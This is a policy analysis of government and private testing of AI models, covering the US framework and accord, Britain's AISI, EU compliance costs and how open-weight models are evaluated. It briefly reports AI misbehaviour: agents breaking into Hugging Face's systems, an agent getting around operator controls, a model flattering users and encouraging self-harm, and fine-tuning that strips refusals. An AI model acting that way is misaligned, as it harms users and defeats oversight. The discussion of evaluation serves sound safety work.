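The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but it did not release the document, the test metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The text was still secret on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) covered the latest demands for answers. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under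 freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some companies know more about the rules than the public does. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the big developers have read them, while open-source developers largely missed the preview. A developer that hasn't read the rules can ask whether its model is covered, but the answer would apply only to that model, come after the developer had already spent money on it, and not show how close the next model was to the threshold. To ask, a foreign laboratory would also have to hand its model to an American intelligence agency, which Ropes & Gray expect would raise security concerns in its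 home country.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models on published test questions and a detailed account of the tests might help attackers. Neither is a reason to keep the procedure secret, such as how a company applies, how long it waits for an answer and what happens to the model afterwards. Publishing the procedure would help smaller developers and take very little of the testers' time.

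It is also disputed how voluntary the framework is. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, cites the government's actions after the June order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

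The export controls did not come from the framework, which was unfinished at the time. The think tank also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a developer that saw these events would have good reason to cooperate. OpenAI had been discussing its plans with officials before the launch and resolved the matter in 12 days. A company without those contacts might take longer. However, both cases involve leading developers, and officials might have no interest in a less capable model.

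### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. It sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

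CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process to ensure its models do not access other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have held the board committee's first meeting.

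Smaller developers have no obligations under the accord, but they may feel its effects later because the signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Ropes & Gray warned that the June order could have a similar effect, because people begin to treat a voluntary scheme as the normal standard of care once most of an industry has joined it. Customers or insurers could then ask a small firm for an external audit under standards that six very large companies wrote for themselves.

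### Britain, Japan and the European Union

Britain's AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to an admiring CEPA essay by a Google public policy fellow. These are much the same companies that the United States tests. AISI also publishes methods and findings through Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations, which small laboratories can use without permission. They still need suitable test tasks, computing power and someone who can interpret the results.

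AISI's access to models depends on the US government as well as the companies. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying only certain US organisations could use it. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

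Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. The institute has published guides to evaluation and to red teaming (adversarial testing). Developers can follow these guides without an agreement, so the guides reach more developers than a programme of government tests, but following them does not provide an outside opinion on the model.

The European Union's AI Office can demand access to a model, so it doesn't depend on agreements, but it is limited by the size of its staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each provider that received a request for information in August.

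### How much testing governments can do

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The United States has most of the leading developers but spends far less than Britain on its civilian tester, although this comparison leaves out whatever the NSA spends on its classified tests.

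NIST reported in May 2026 that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month if all of them took place after the first agreements in August 2024. Several could be evaluations of the same model, since developers often hand over more than one version. At that rate, the center would struggle to keep up with even a few large companies that each release several models a year.

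The center has problems besides money. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften the findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence.

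The end of publication matters most to developers without an agreement. A company that works with the center can still get its findings directly, but published reports were one of the few ways for everyone else to see what government testers looked for and what they considered a bad result. The government still publishes some guidance. In October, CAISSI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, such as an AI agent that gets around its operator's controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Any laboratory can use them, but they cover incident response and don't specify how capable a model must be to concern the government.

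Making the tests compulsory would not increase the number of people available to run them. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access before release. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. This would protect a small company from waiting indefinitely behind larger ones, but some models would be released untested if the NSA had too few staff.

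### Which smaller developers governments have tested

NIST's announcement of more than 40 evaluations does not list the models, so a smaller developer's model could be among them, but there is little public evidence of this. The announced American and British agreements are all with very large companies, and the clearest case of a government testing a less wealthy laboratory's models took place without an agreement. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its weights. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download the weights.

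A company with a testing agreement hears about weaknesses privately and can fix them before release. The American government, however, published its criticisms of DeepSeek's models when they were already in use. A government can test any open-weight model after release, but a small developer can't rely on such testing for help before release, when the findings would be most useful.

Laboratories that train modest models probably lose little by having no testing agreement, since their models are unlikely to be the first to reach a dangerous level of ability. Downstream modifiers can look up the original developer's published test results, though these may not hold for the modified version. Mid-sized laboratories near the frontier have the most to lose, because their models may be capable enough to need specialist testing. In the United States, they would have to seek that testing under a framework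 whose text they may not have seen.

### Private evaluators and auditors

Private evaluators are the main alternative, and the field is small and specialised. CEPA names two of the best known. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, tests whether models can act and copy themselves without human help. Apollo Research in London tests for deception and for scheming, the hidden pursuit of a goal that the developer did not intend. A laboratory worried about biological weapons would need other specialists, so a particular client can use only some of the evaluators in the field.

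AI auditors have no common qualification, so they are hard to count. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor. Illinois requires auditors to be independent of the client and to have experience in frontier safety. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors. A register could help a small firm with no contacts in the field find an auditor, but it would not by itself show that the auditor's tests were good.

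A stricter qualification would be difficult to write now because testing methods are unsettled. Sayash Kapoor, who researches AI agent evaluations, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. In the Spanish version of the AP story carried by América TeVé, he explains that older methods checked only whether the agent had made the right booking and would have missed a serious mistake along the way. Two auditors with similar credentials could check different things and reach different conclusions.

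Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. He is promoting a bill for such reviews, so he has reason to stress this. But his point about clearances is hard to dispute for the NSA's classified tests, because a private evaluator without clearance can't tell a client how its model would do on them.

Demand for auditors will rise soon. The six signatories of the accord are due to hire one each by the end of 2026, and Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also agree to use outside evaluators in most cases. All these clients are large or have models that fall under the EU's strictest duties. If the number of auditors grows slowly, smaller clients will probably wait longer or pay more, because large clients can offer auditors long contracts and interesting models. A mid-sized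 laboratory in Europe is the most exposed to these delays and higher prices, because it may need an outside evaluator for the Code and would compete with the largest companies to hire one.

The Illinois audits may need fewer experienced evaluators than the timetable suggests. They are compliance audits, and much of the work is reading records and interviewing staff. An accounting firm could do most of it with a few AI specialists on the team. Only an experienced evaluator can design a test and run it on the model, but the law does not require the auditor to do either. Firms that want to enter the market also have until 2028 to recruit and train staff.

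The pressure would be greater if lawmakers extended audits to smaller companies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Nat Purser, the institute's director of US policy, argues that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful and their behaviour harder to explain. That is a good reason to audit a capable model regardless of its developer's revenue. If "frontier developer" meant the same as in the state laws, the proposal would also cover companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which Illinois exempts from its audit. They would need auditors at the same time as the six signatories.

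### Testing the most capable models first

Defenders of the present arrangement usually argue that because testers are scarce, they should start with the most capable models. New dangerous abilities are likely to appear there first, and finding them early gives governments time to prepare before cheaper models catch up. AISI appears to work on this principle. According to Mint, its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that its relationships with developers let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". At two evaluations a month, testing a modest model would delay testing a more powerful one.

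This is a convincing reason to leave out laboratories far from the frontier. It is weaker for a mid-sized laboratory whose model is only slightly behind the leaders, particularly if it plans to release the weights. Testers might reasonably prioritize that model over a minor update from a large company, because only the large company can still restrict its model after release.

The principle also requires testers to know which models are the most capable, and under a voluntary system they mostly learn this from companies that already have agreements. A laboratory with no agreement could release a very capable model that no government tester had seen. CAISSI or AISI could look for such models by letting any developer submit a model for a small set of screening tasks, and reserving the full evaluation for those that score highly. Even this would take staff time, which CAISSI has little of, and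 a developer that did not want attention could choose not to submit its model.

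## What it costs to meet several sets of rules

Developers that cannot get a government to test their models pay for testing themselves, and each additional country can add to the cost. A detailed 2023 estimate put the cost of testing and documenting one large model under a strict draft of the EU's AI Act at between €0.8 million and €1.4 million. That sum would be negligible for the largest companies. A small company's costs depend heavily on whether authorities abroad accept the tests it has already run.

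### One-off and repeated costs

A developer pays for preparation once and then maintains it. The remaining costs recur with each new model and each country where the developer releases it.

| Part of the bill | One-off cost | Cost for each model | Extra cost in each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | Building tasks and a harness | Computing power and staff time | New runs if the authority wants different tasks or settings |
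| Expert red-teaming | Finding and vetting experts | The experts' time | Experts in local languages, or in harms that only some countries cover |
| Documentation | A record-keeping system | A file on the model | Translation and rewriting for local forms |
| Legal advice | A general compliance plan | Checking whether the model crosses a threshold | Reading each law and its amendments |
| Audits | Putting records in order | Little, if the audit is annual | A second audit if the authority rejects the first |
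| Local representative | None | None | Appointment and a yearly fee |
| Incident reporting | Monitoring and an on-call rota | Adjusting the monitoring | A separate report to each authority |

The computing bill depends heavily on how long the model works on each task. For example, a developer might set its model 100 tasks, allow ten attempts at each and pay $5 per million tokens (all invented figures). The computing would cost $12,500 at 2.5 million tokens per attempt and $250,000 at 50 million. AISI used both token budgets in its cyber estimates. If one authority accepts the short runs and another requires the long ones, a developer can often avoid paying for both by doing the long runs first and taking the short-run results from the same logs.

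Legal advice is harder to reuse. A lawyer who has read California's law still has to read New York's, even though the texts are similar. Developers can't share a local representative between countries. Article 54 of the AI Act requires most model providers outside the EU to appoint one there, while South Korea requires only fairly large foreign companies to do so.

A single incident could require separate reports to several American states. Filling in the forms takes little work. It costs more to have someone available who can decide within New York's 72-hour deadline whether an incident must be reported, especially in a firm with ten employees. Reports may be rare, however. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even this did not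 trigger California's reporting duty, because the law defines critical incidents narrowly.

### Estimates for one set of rules

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of most of these parts for developers of general-purpose models. The nonprofit, which wanted stricter rules for such models, based its estimates on the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, which it considered the most demanding version under negotiation. It combined advertised salaries, interviews with AI companies and evaluators, and product certification fees in other industries. The totals below add up its figures.

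| Training compute (operations) | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documentation and quality system | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

Internal testing of the smallest model takes five extra people three months. Three are operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers on about €425,000. The Future Society assumes this work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. An outside evaluator charges $3,000 a day for ten days a month, plus a fixed €30,000. Including the time the developer's own staff spend helping, one outside evaluation costs about €92,000. Larger models cost more to evaluate because they are more likely to fail and need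 a second evaluation. The Future Society puts that chance at 10% for the smallest model and 90% for the largest. The largest model's evaluation also takes three months instead of one.

Between the smallest and largest models, investment rises 33-fold, from about €61 million to €2 billion, while the compliance cost rises by only 72%. The Future Society concludes that this cost is negligible for every developer it considered, which is right on its assumptions, but those developers were all companies like OpenAI, Google and Baidu. The investment figures include buying the chips outright and, even for the smallest model, €41 million for staff, based on half of OpenAI's payroll in 2022. For a laboratory that rented its chips and spent €10 million in total, the same €824,000 compliance cost would be 8% of the budget.

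The estimate also assumes that the developer already has a red team, and includes only the cost of additional work. A small laboratory might have to build that team first. On the other hand, The Future Society used San Francisco salaries, which it says are usually two to three times European ones. It listed no separate charge for the computing power needed for tests, which matters more now that some tests run for tens of millions of tokens.

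The adopted Act costs the developer of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations much less than the draft would have. The developer has only the Article 53 duties, which include neither evaluations for dangerous capabilities nor a quality management system (formal procedures for checking and recording the company's work). Of the €824,000, only the technical documentation remains, at €20,000 to €30,000. The developer must also produce a copyright policy and a training-data summary, which the estimate did not cover. A mid-sized laboratory that has Article 55 duties and signs the Code of Practice could pay close to the full €981,000.

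Audit costs vary even more with scope. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days on the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which covered seven questions agreed in advance, and that they were not allowed to query the main model involved. At The Future Society's daily rate, those 18 researcher-days would cost $54,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes much larger audits, in which outsiders examine a company's systems and practices against standards and verify its safety claims with deep access to non-public information.

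A developer may be able to lower an auditor's bill by granting more access. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying how much of the model's internal workings the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how large a neural network it used to analyse the answers. More questions and a larger network helped more than access did in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but access was decisive in detecting that a developer had swapped one answer for another. The first two audits used small, purpose-built classifiers, so they don't show what auditing a frontier model would cost. Still, the results suggest that a small developer should ask what an audit is meant to find before paying for more testing.

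### The 17% and €400,000 figures

People arguing about the AI Act often cite two higher figures, a 17% increase in the cost of an AI project and a cost of €400,000 for a small firm. Both are for the Act's "high-risk" systems, so they may apply to a firm that builds a product on someone else's model but not to the model's developer.

The €400,000 comes from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release for a 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller drew on a study for the European Commission led by CEPS, another think tank, which objected to how he used it. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which it took to be about 10% of all AI systems, and only to companies that met none of the requirements beforehand. CEPS had estimated that a quality management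 system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from nothing and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller probably added the €330,000 and the €71,400 together.

In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defends including the quality system in the cost, while Commission staff reply that most companies making AI already have one. Mueller's point is stronger for start-ups, which are the most likely to lack one. But with the system included, €400,000 is roughly the cost of the first year. Later years cost far less, and CEPS notes that further products also become cheaper once the system exists.

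Researchers still repeat both numbers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites them, as does *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which argues that costs this high give firms a reason to look for ways around the Act. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) links the 17% to compliance assessments that cost €7,500 per system, but €7,500 is 17% of the cost only for a very small project of about €44,000.

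Other estimates for high-risk systems are similar. *Making digital regulation work*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that following the EU's technical standards will cost small firms about €200,000 or more a year. According to the essay, about 35 standards are planned, and implementing a single one can take 6 to 12 months. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece against the Act in The Parliament Magazine, puts the cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. A downstream firm should treat these figures as warnings of how large the cost could be and work out its own figure from the procedures it already has.

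### The cost of adding countries

A simple model separates the cost of testing from the cost of differing rules:

total cost = *C*[1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*)] + *nd*

*C* is the cost of the common tests, *n* is the number of jurisdictions, *s* is the share of the testing work that the developer can reuse, and *d* is the cost of local paperwork in each jurisdiction. The developer pays for the full tests once, then repeats the share it can't reuse, 1 − *s*, in each of the other *n* − 1 jurisdictions. It also pays for the paperwork in all *n* jurisdictions.

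With invented figures of *C* = $1 million, *d* = $0.2 million and *n* = 5:

- If the developer can reuse nothing (*s* = 0), it pays $5 million for tests and $1 million for paperwork, or $6 million.
- If it can reuse 80% (*s* = 0.8), it pays $1.8 million for tests and $1 million for paperwork, or $2.8 million.
- If it can reuse everything (*s* = 1), it pays $1 million for tests and $1 million for paperwork, or $2 million.

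A bill of $2.8 million is 14% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 million and 0.014% for one that earns $20 billion.

Differing rules account for only part of the smaller company's costs, since complying in a single jurisdiction would cost *C* + *d*, or $1.2 million, which is 6% of its revenue. The other four jurisdictions add $1.6 million if the company can reuse 80% of its tests, half for repeated testing and half for paperwork. Even if every authority accepted the same test, the company would still pay $0.8 million more in paperwork than it would under one set of rules.

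The formula treats every jurisdiction as demanding the same tests, which makes the example worse than what most developers face today. A more realistic version gives each jurisdiction *i* its own values:

total cost = *C*₁ + Σ(1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*ᵢ + Σ*d*ᵢ

The first sum covers every jurisdiction except the first, and the second covers all of them. The developer of the middle model in the earlier comparison pays for the EU's evaluation, and the American states add no further cost. If the developer also offers a public chatbot in China, it pays almost the full cost of the Chinese assessment because it can reuse little of the European work. But marking a few thousand answers and samples of training data probably costs much less than building a simulated company network.

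The large model costs more to bring into compliance. If its developer is below the American revenue threshold, the three states add only short reports, counted under *d*. South Korea may require a risk assessment, but the developer should be able to reuse much of its European evaluation there because the Korean law sets no score. The developer's total cost therefore depends more on the EU and China than on how many American states have a law.

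These totals are for one model. A company that releases three models a year may pay most of the testing cost three times, while its legal advice and record-keeping system serve all three.

Language models might reduce the cost of the paperwork. Marino and colleagues asked legal experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how well 120 invented excerpts of technical documentation complied with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and gave ten language models the same task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but 7 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini, however, rated 54% of the excerpts as more compliant than the experts did. A small firm that relied on such a model to save a lawyer's fee could submit documents that break the law.

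### Evidence from privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the usual example of a rule that hurt small firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and new app launches then fell by 47.2%.

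The apps that disappeared had a combined market share of only about 3%. The drop in new apps mattered more, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, so fewer launches also meant fewer successes. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%.

It is hard to be sure how much of this the law caused, because Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. In the following year, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. Either the law changed behaviour worldwide or something else was also removing apps. Two findings suggest the law played a part. Apps that asked for sensitive data were almost twice as likely as others to disappear within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%). New arrivals also halved in Apple's store, which makes a change in Google's policies a less likely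 explanation.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. Of these, 85% named administrative burdens as a difficulty and 48% named additional costs. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers still in business, so it may understate the effect.

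The study is good evidence that compliance costs can remove products that earn little, but poor evidence about differing national rules, because one purpose of the GDPR was to harmonise privacy law across the EU. Its numbers do not transfer to AI models, because the GDPR applied to very small apps and limited what they could earn from targeted advertising. The testing laws exempt most small developers and do not limit their revenue. The closest parallel is probably a firm with several little-used modified models, which might withdraw some of them if each needed its own documentation.

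In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining the most.

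Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, websites still used 6% fewer suppliers and the market was still 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues point out that regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites had little reason to keep avoiding small suppliers. Stricter enforcement might have made the effect last longer.

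This result is relevant to AI firms that sell to other businesses. A small supplier can lose customers even if it complies with the law, because a large supplier seems less risky. The comparison is imperfect because websites could themselves be fined for how they shared data with suppliers. A business that uses an AI model is not usually responsible for whether the developer tested it before release, so it has less reason to switch suppliers.

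### Evidence from product standards

Export records provide more direct evidence on the effects of differing national rules. Fontagné, Orefice and colleagues (2015), in *Product standards and margins of trade*, matched French firms' export records with foreign rules on food safety and on animal and plant health that governments had raised as a concern at the World Trade Organization (WTO). An early version of the study covered exports from 1995 to 2005. They found that these rules kept some French exporters out of a market and reduced the sales of others, and that both effects were weaker for big firms.

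El-Enbaby, Hendy and Zaki (2014), in *Do Product Standards Matter for Margins of Trade In Egypt?*, used the same kind of WTO data for Egyptian exporters. They found that the rules made a firm less likely to start selling a new product in a new country but had no significant effect on the value of what it sold. We would expect this pattern when most of the cost comes on entering a market, as it does with repeated tests and local paperwork for an AI model. Once a developer has met those requirements, serving another thousand users requires no further compliance work.

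The trade studies support the claim that differing rules burden small firms more, but the effects on AI developers may well be smaller than those the studies found. The studies cover rules that governments complained about at the WTO because they found them restrictive, so they leave out ordinary differences that cause little trouble. A food exporter may also have to change how it grows or treats its product for one country, while an AI developer can often release the same model everywhere with different documents.

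### Whether exemptions remove the burden

The main objection to this argument is that most small developers fall below the thresholds, which is largely true of laboratories that train modest models. Their main cost is the EU's documentation, which probably runs to tens of thousands of euros. In the formula, their *C* is close to zero and their *n* is one or two.

Some people argue that the burden still reaches exempt firms through customers, insurers and uncertainty. Evidence from the GDPR makes the argument about customers credible, at least for a few months after a law takes effect. A bank or hospital that buys AI software may ask every supplier for the same test results, because one questionnaire is easier to manage than several. An insurer could charge an unaudited firm more. Either would bring back the cost of testing for an exempt firm. However, a customer can also accept the original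 developer's results or a simple test of the finished product, which would cost a downstream firm much less than a full evaluation.

Uncertainty costs money because even an exempt firm has to find out that it is exempt. Faveri and colleagues refer to datasets of more than 200 American state and federal AI laws and over 1,400 standards related to AI. In the German app survey, 36% of developers said they lacked detailed knowledge of the GDPR, and one had withdrawn several small apps partly because the legal situation was unclear. Even specialists can disagree, as in the experiment by Marino and colleagues, where three legal experts rated the same description of a credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5 for compliance.

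*The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma, 2026) reviewed 45 articles and identified fragmented rules and excessive burdens on small and medium-sized firms as two of the three main problems. The review shows that the concern is widespread in fields such as healthcare and finance, but it does not measure what the burden costs.

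Uncertainty about whether the rules apply should be a small problem for a laboratory far from the frontier, which can estimate its training compute in a few minutes. It is a larger problem for downstream modifiers, who may not know how much compute went into the original model or whether their changes make them its provider. They may need legal advice even if they turn out to have no new duties.

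Mid-sized laboratories near the frontier have the strongest complaint about cost, though differing rules account for only part of that cost. The estimated €981,000 for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is about 5% of a company's annual turnover if it turns over €20 million. Such a company would pay most of that even if no other country regulated AI.

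## How open-weight models have to be tested

An open-weight model needs a different kind of test from a hosted one, which people use through the developer's servers. Testers can examine a hosted model together with its filters, monitoring and account checks. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it without those protections and can change it.

### Why results for a hosted model do not carry over

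In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but copies already downloaded would still work.

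Besides the loss of monitoring, Casper and colleagues describe two other differences:

- Users can switch off any safeguard that runs outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers.
- Users can change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. This can remove refusals or add harmful abilities, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

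Flaws are also harder to fix in open models. A company that hosts a model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch to it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open GLM models.

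Fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally erode its refusals, and standard evaluations often fail to flag the change, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). This is mainly a problem for downstream modifiers. A firm that adapts a model to answer questions about insurance could make it more willing to help with something dangerous, and the original developer's test results would no longer apply to the firm's version.

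Hosted models have some of the same weaknesses. Users can trick them into giving harmful answers, and researchers have removed their safeguards through services that let customers fine-tune them. But the company running such a service can monitor it and shut it down.

### What an adequate test covers

Testers of an open model should start by removing everything that isn't included in the download. If a hosted model scores well because a filter catches dangerous requests, that score doesn't measure the safety of a copy without the filter.

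Evaluators also need to test modified copies of open-weight models. In what Casper and colleagues call a model tampering evaluation, testers alter the model as a capable misuser might and then measure what it can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using capture-the-flag exercises for the cyber version, and compared them with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous abilities.

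According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this burdensome. A simple pass or fail is therefore not very informative for an open-weight model, and testers should report how much skill, data and computing it took to get a dangerous result. If they didn't get one, they should report how hard they tried, because a better-funded team might still succeed.

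Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, instead of relying on refusals. Casper and colleagues find that this protection lasts better when the filter removes a whole field of science than when it targets a general tendency, such as agreeing to harmful requests. One filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Wallace and colleagues tried another filter on gpt-oss, and it did not work. Developers that rely on filtering therefore still have to test modified copies of the model.

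The test should also allow for better tools and larger token budgets in the future, because people can keep using a downloaded model for years. The developer of a hosted model can retest it when new tools appear and tighten the safeguards. A developer that has released the weights can also retest, but it cannot tighten the safeguards on copies people already have, so its first test should use generous token budgets and the best available harness.

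Finally, the developer has to decide what test result would stop the release. Tse and colleagues argue that the limits should be stricter for open models, because monitoring and restricted access reduce some of the risk of a closed one. A developer can fairly argue that a single release adds little to what anyone can already download, but a series of small steps, each compared only with the last, can add up to a large one.

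### The RAND review of 37 model families

Few developers appear to test open-weight models in ways suited to those models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing practices, largely designed for closed models, do not account for the risks that open weights add. They propose four approaches, which they call "proportional evaluation". They then reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family fulfilled all four approaches, and most fulfilled none.

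Stephen Casper co-wrote both this study and *Open Technical Problems*, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence that current practice is inadequate. But Özcan and colleagues, at a different organisation, also found large differences in developers' safety practices and no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

An outside reviewer can usually count only the tests that a developer has disclosed. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, which released its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, although the framework did not commit it to publishing one. Meta may have run thorough tests, but a reviewer with only public documents could not give it credit for them. The RAND result may therefore understate how much testing developers do. This matters less to a firm choosing a model, because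 it can't rely on undisclosed tests.

Documents can also make a test look better than it was. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 9. METR believed OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. One of these concerned a biology test whose earlier version had overestimated how well models performed, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. Someone who only checked whether OpenAI had run a biology test would have missed the error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting a model's documentation separately from its measured behaviour, which would make this kind of mistake less likely.

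Counting families also gives very different models equal weight. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. A very small model may need little worst-case testing, so the RAND result does not mean that 36 families were dangerous, but buyers and regulators have little evidence about the ones that might be.

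### What a small laboratory would need

The computing for such a test is affordable for many laboratories. Suppose that testers spend 1% of a model's original training compute on making and training modified copies, and that a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour (all invented figures). For the small model in the earlier comparison of laws, which took 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train:

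7.2 × 10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.8 × 10⁷ seconds, or 5,000 hours, which costs $10,000.

For the middle model, at 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations, the same share comes to 87,500 hours and $175,000. Running the tests adds little by comparison. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one attempt at its simulated company network, with a budget of 100 million tokens, costs about $46 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, so ten attempts would cost about $460.

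The very largest models are an exception. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that one configuration for running Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses at least 64 specialised chips. Unlike Moonshot, a university group or small firm that wanted to check the model probably doesn't have that equipment.

Qualified staff are harder to find than chips. A laboratory needs researchers who can get the most out of a modified model and specialists who can judge whether the result is dangerous. OpenAI had its own researchers and could also call on METR and other outside reviewers. The Future Society's cost estimate did not include the cost of building such a team.

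| Part of the test | What the laboratory needs | Whether a shared tester could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing without outside safeguards | Ordinary test software and some staff time | Yes |
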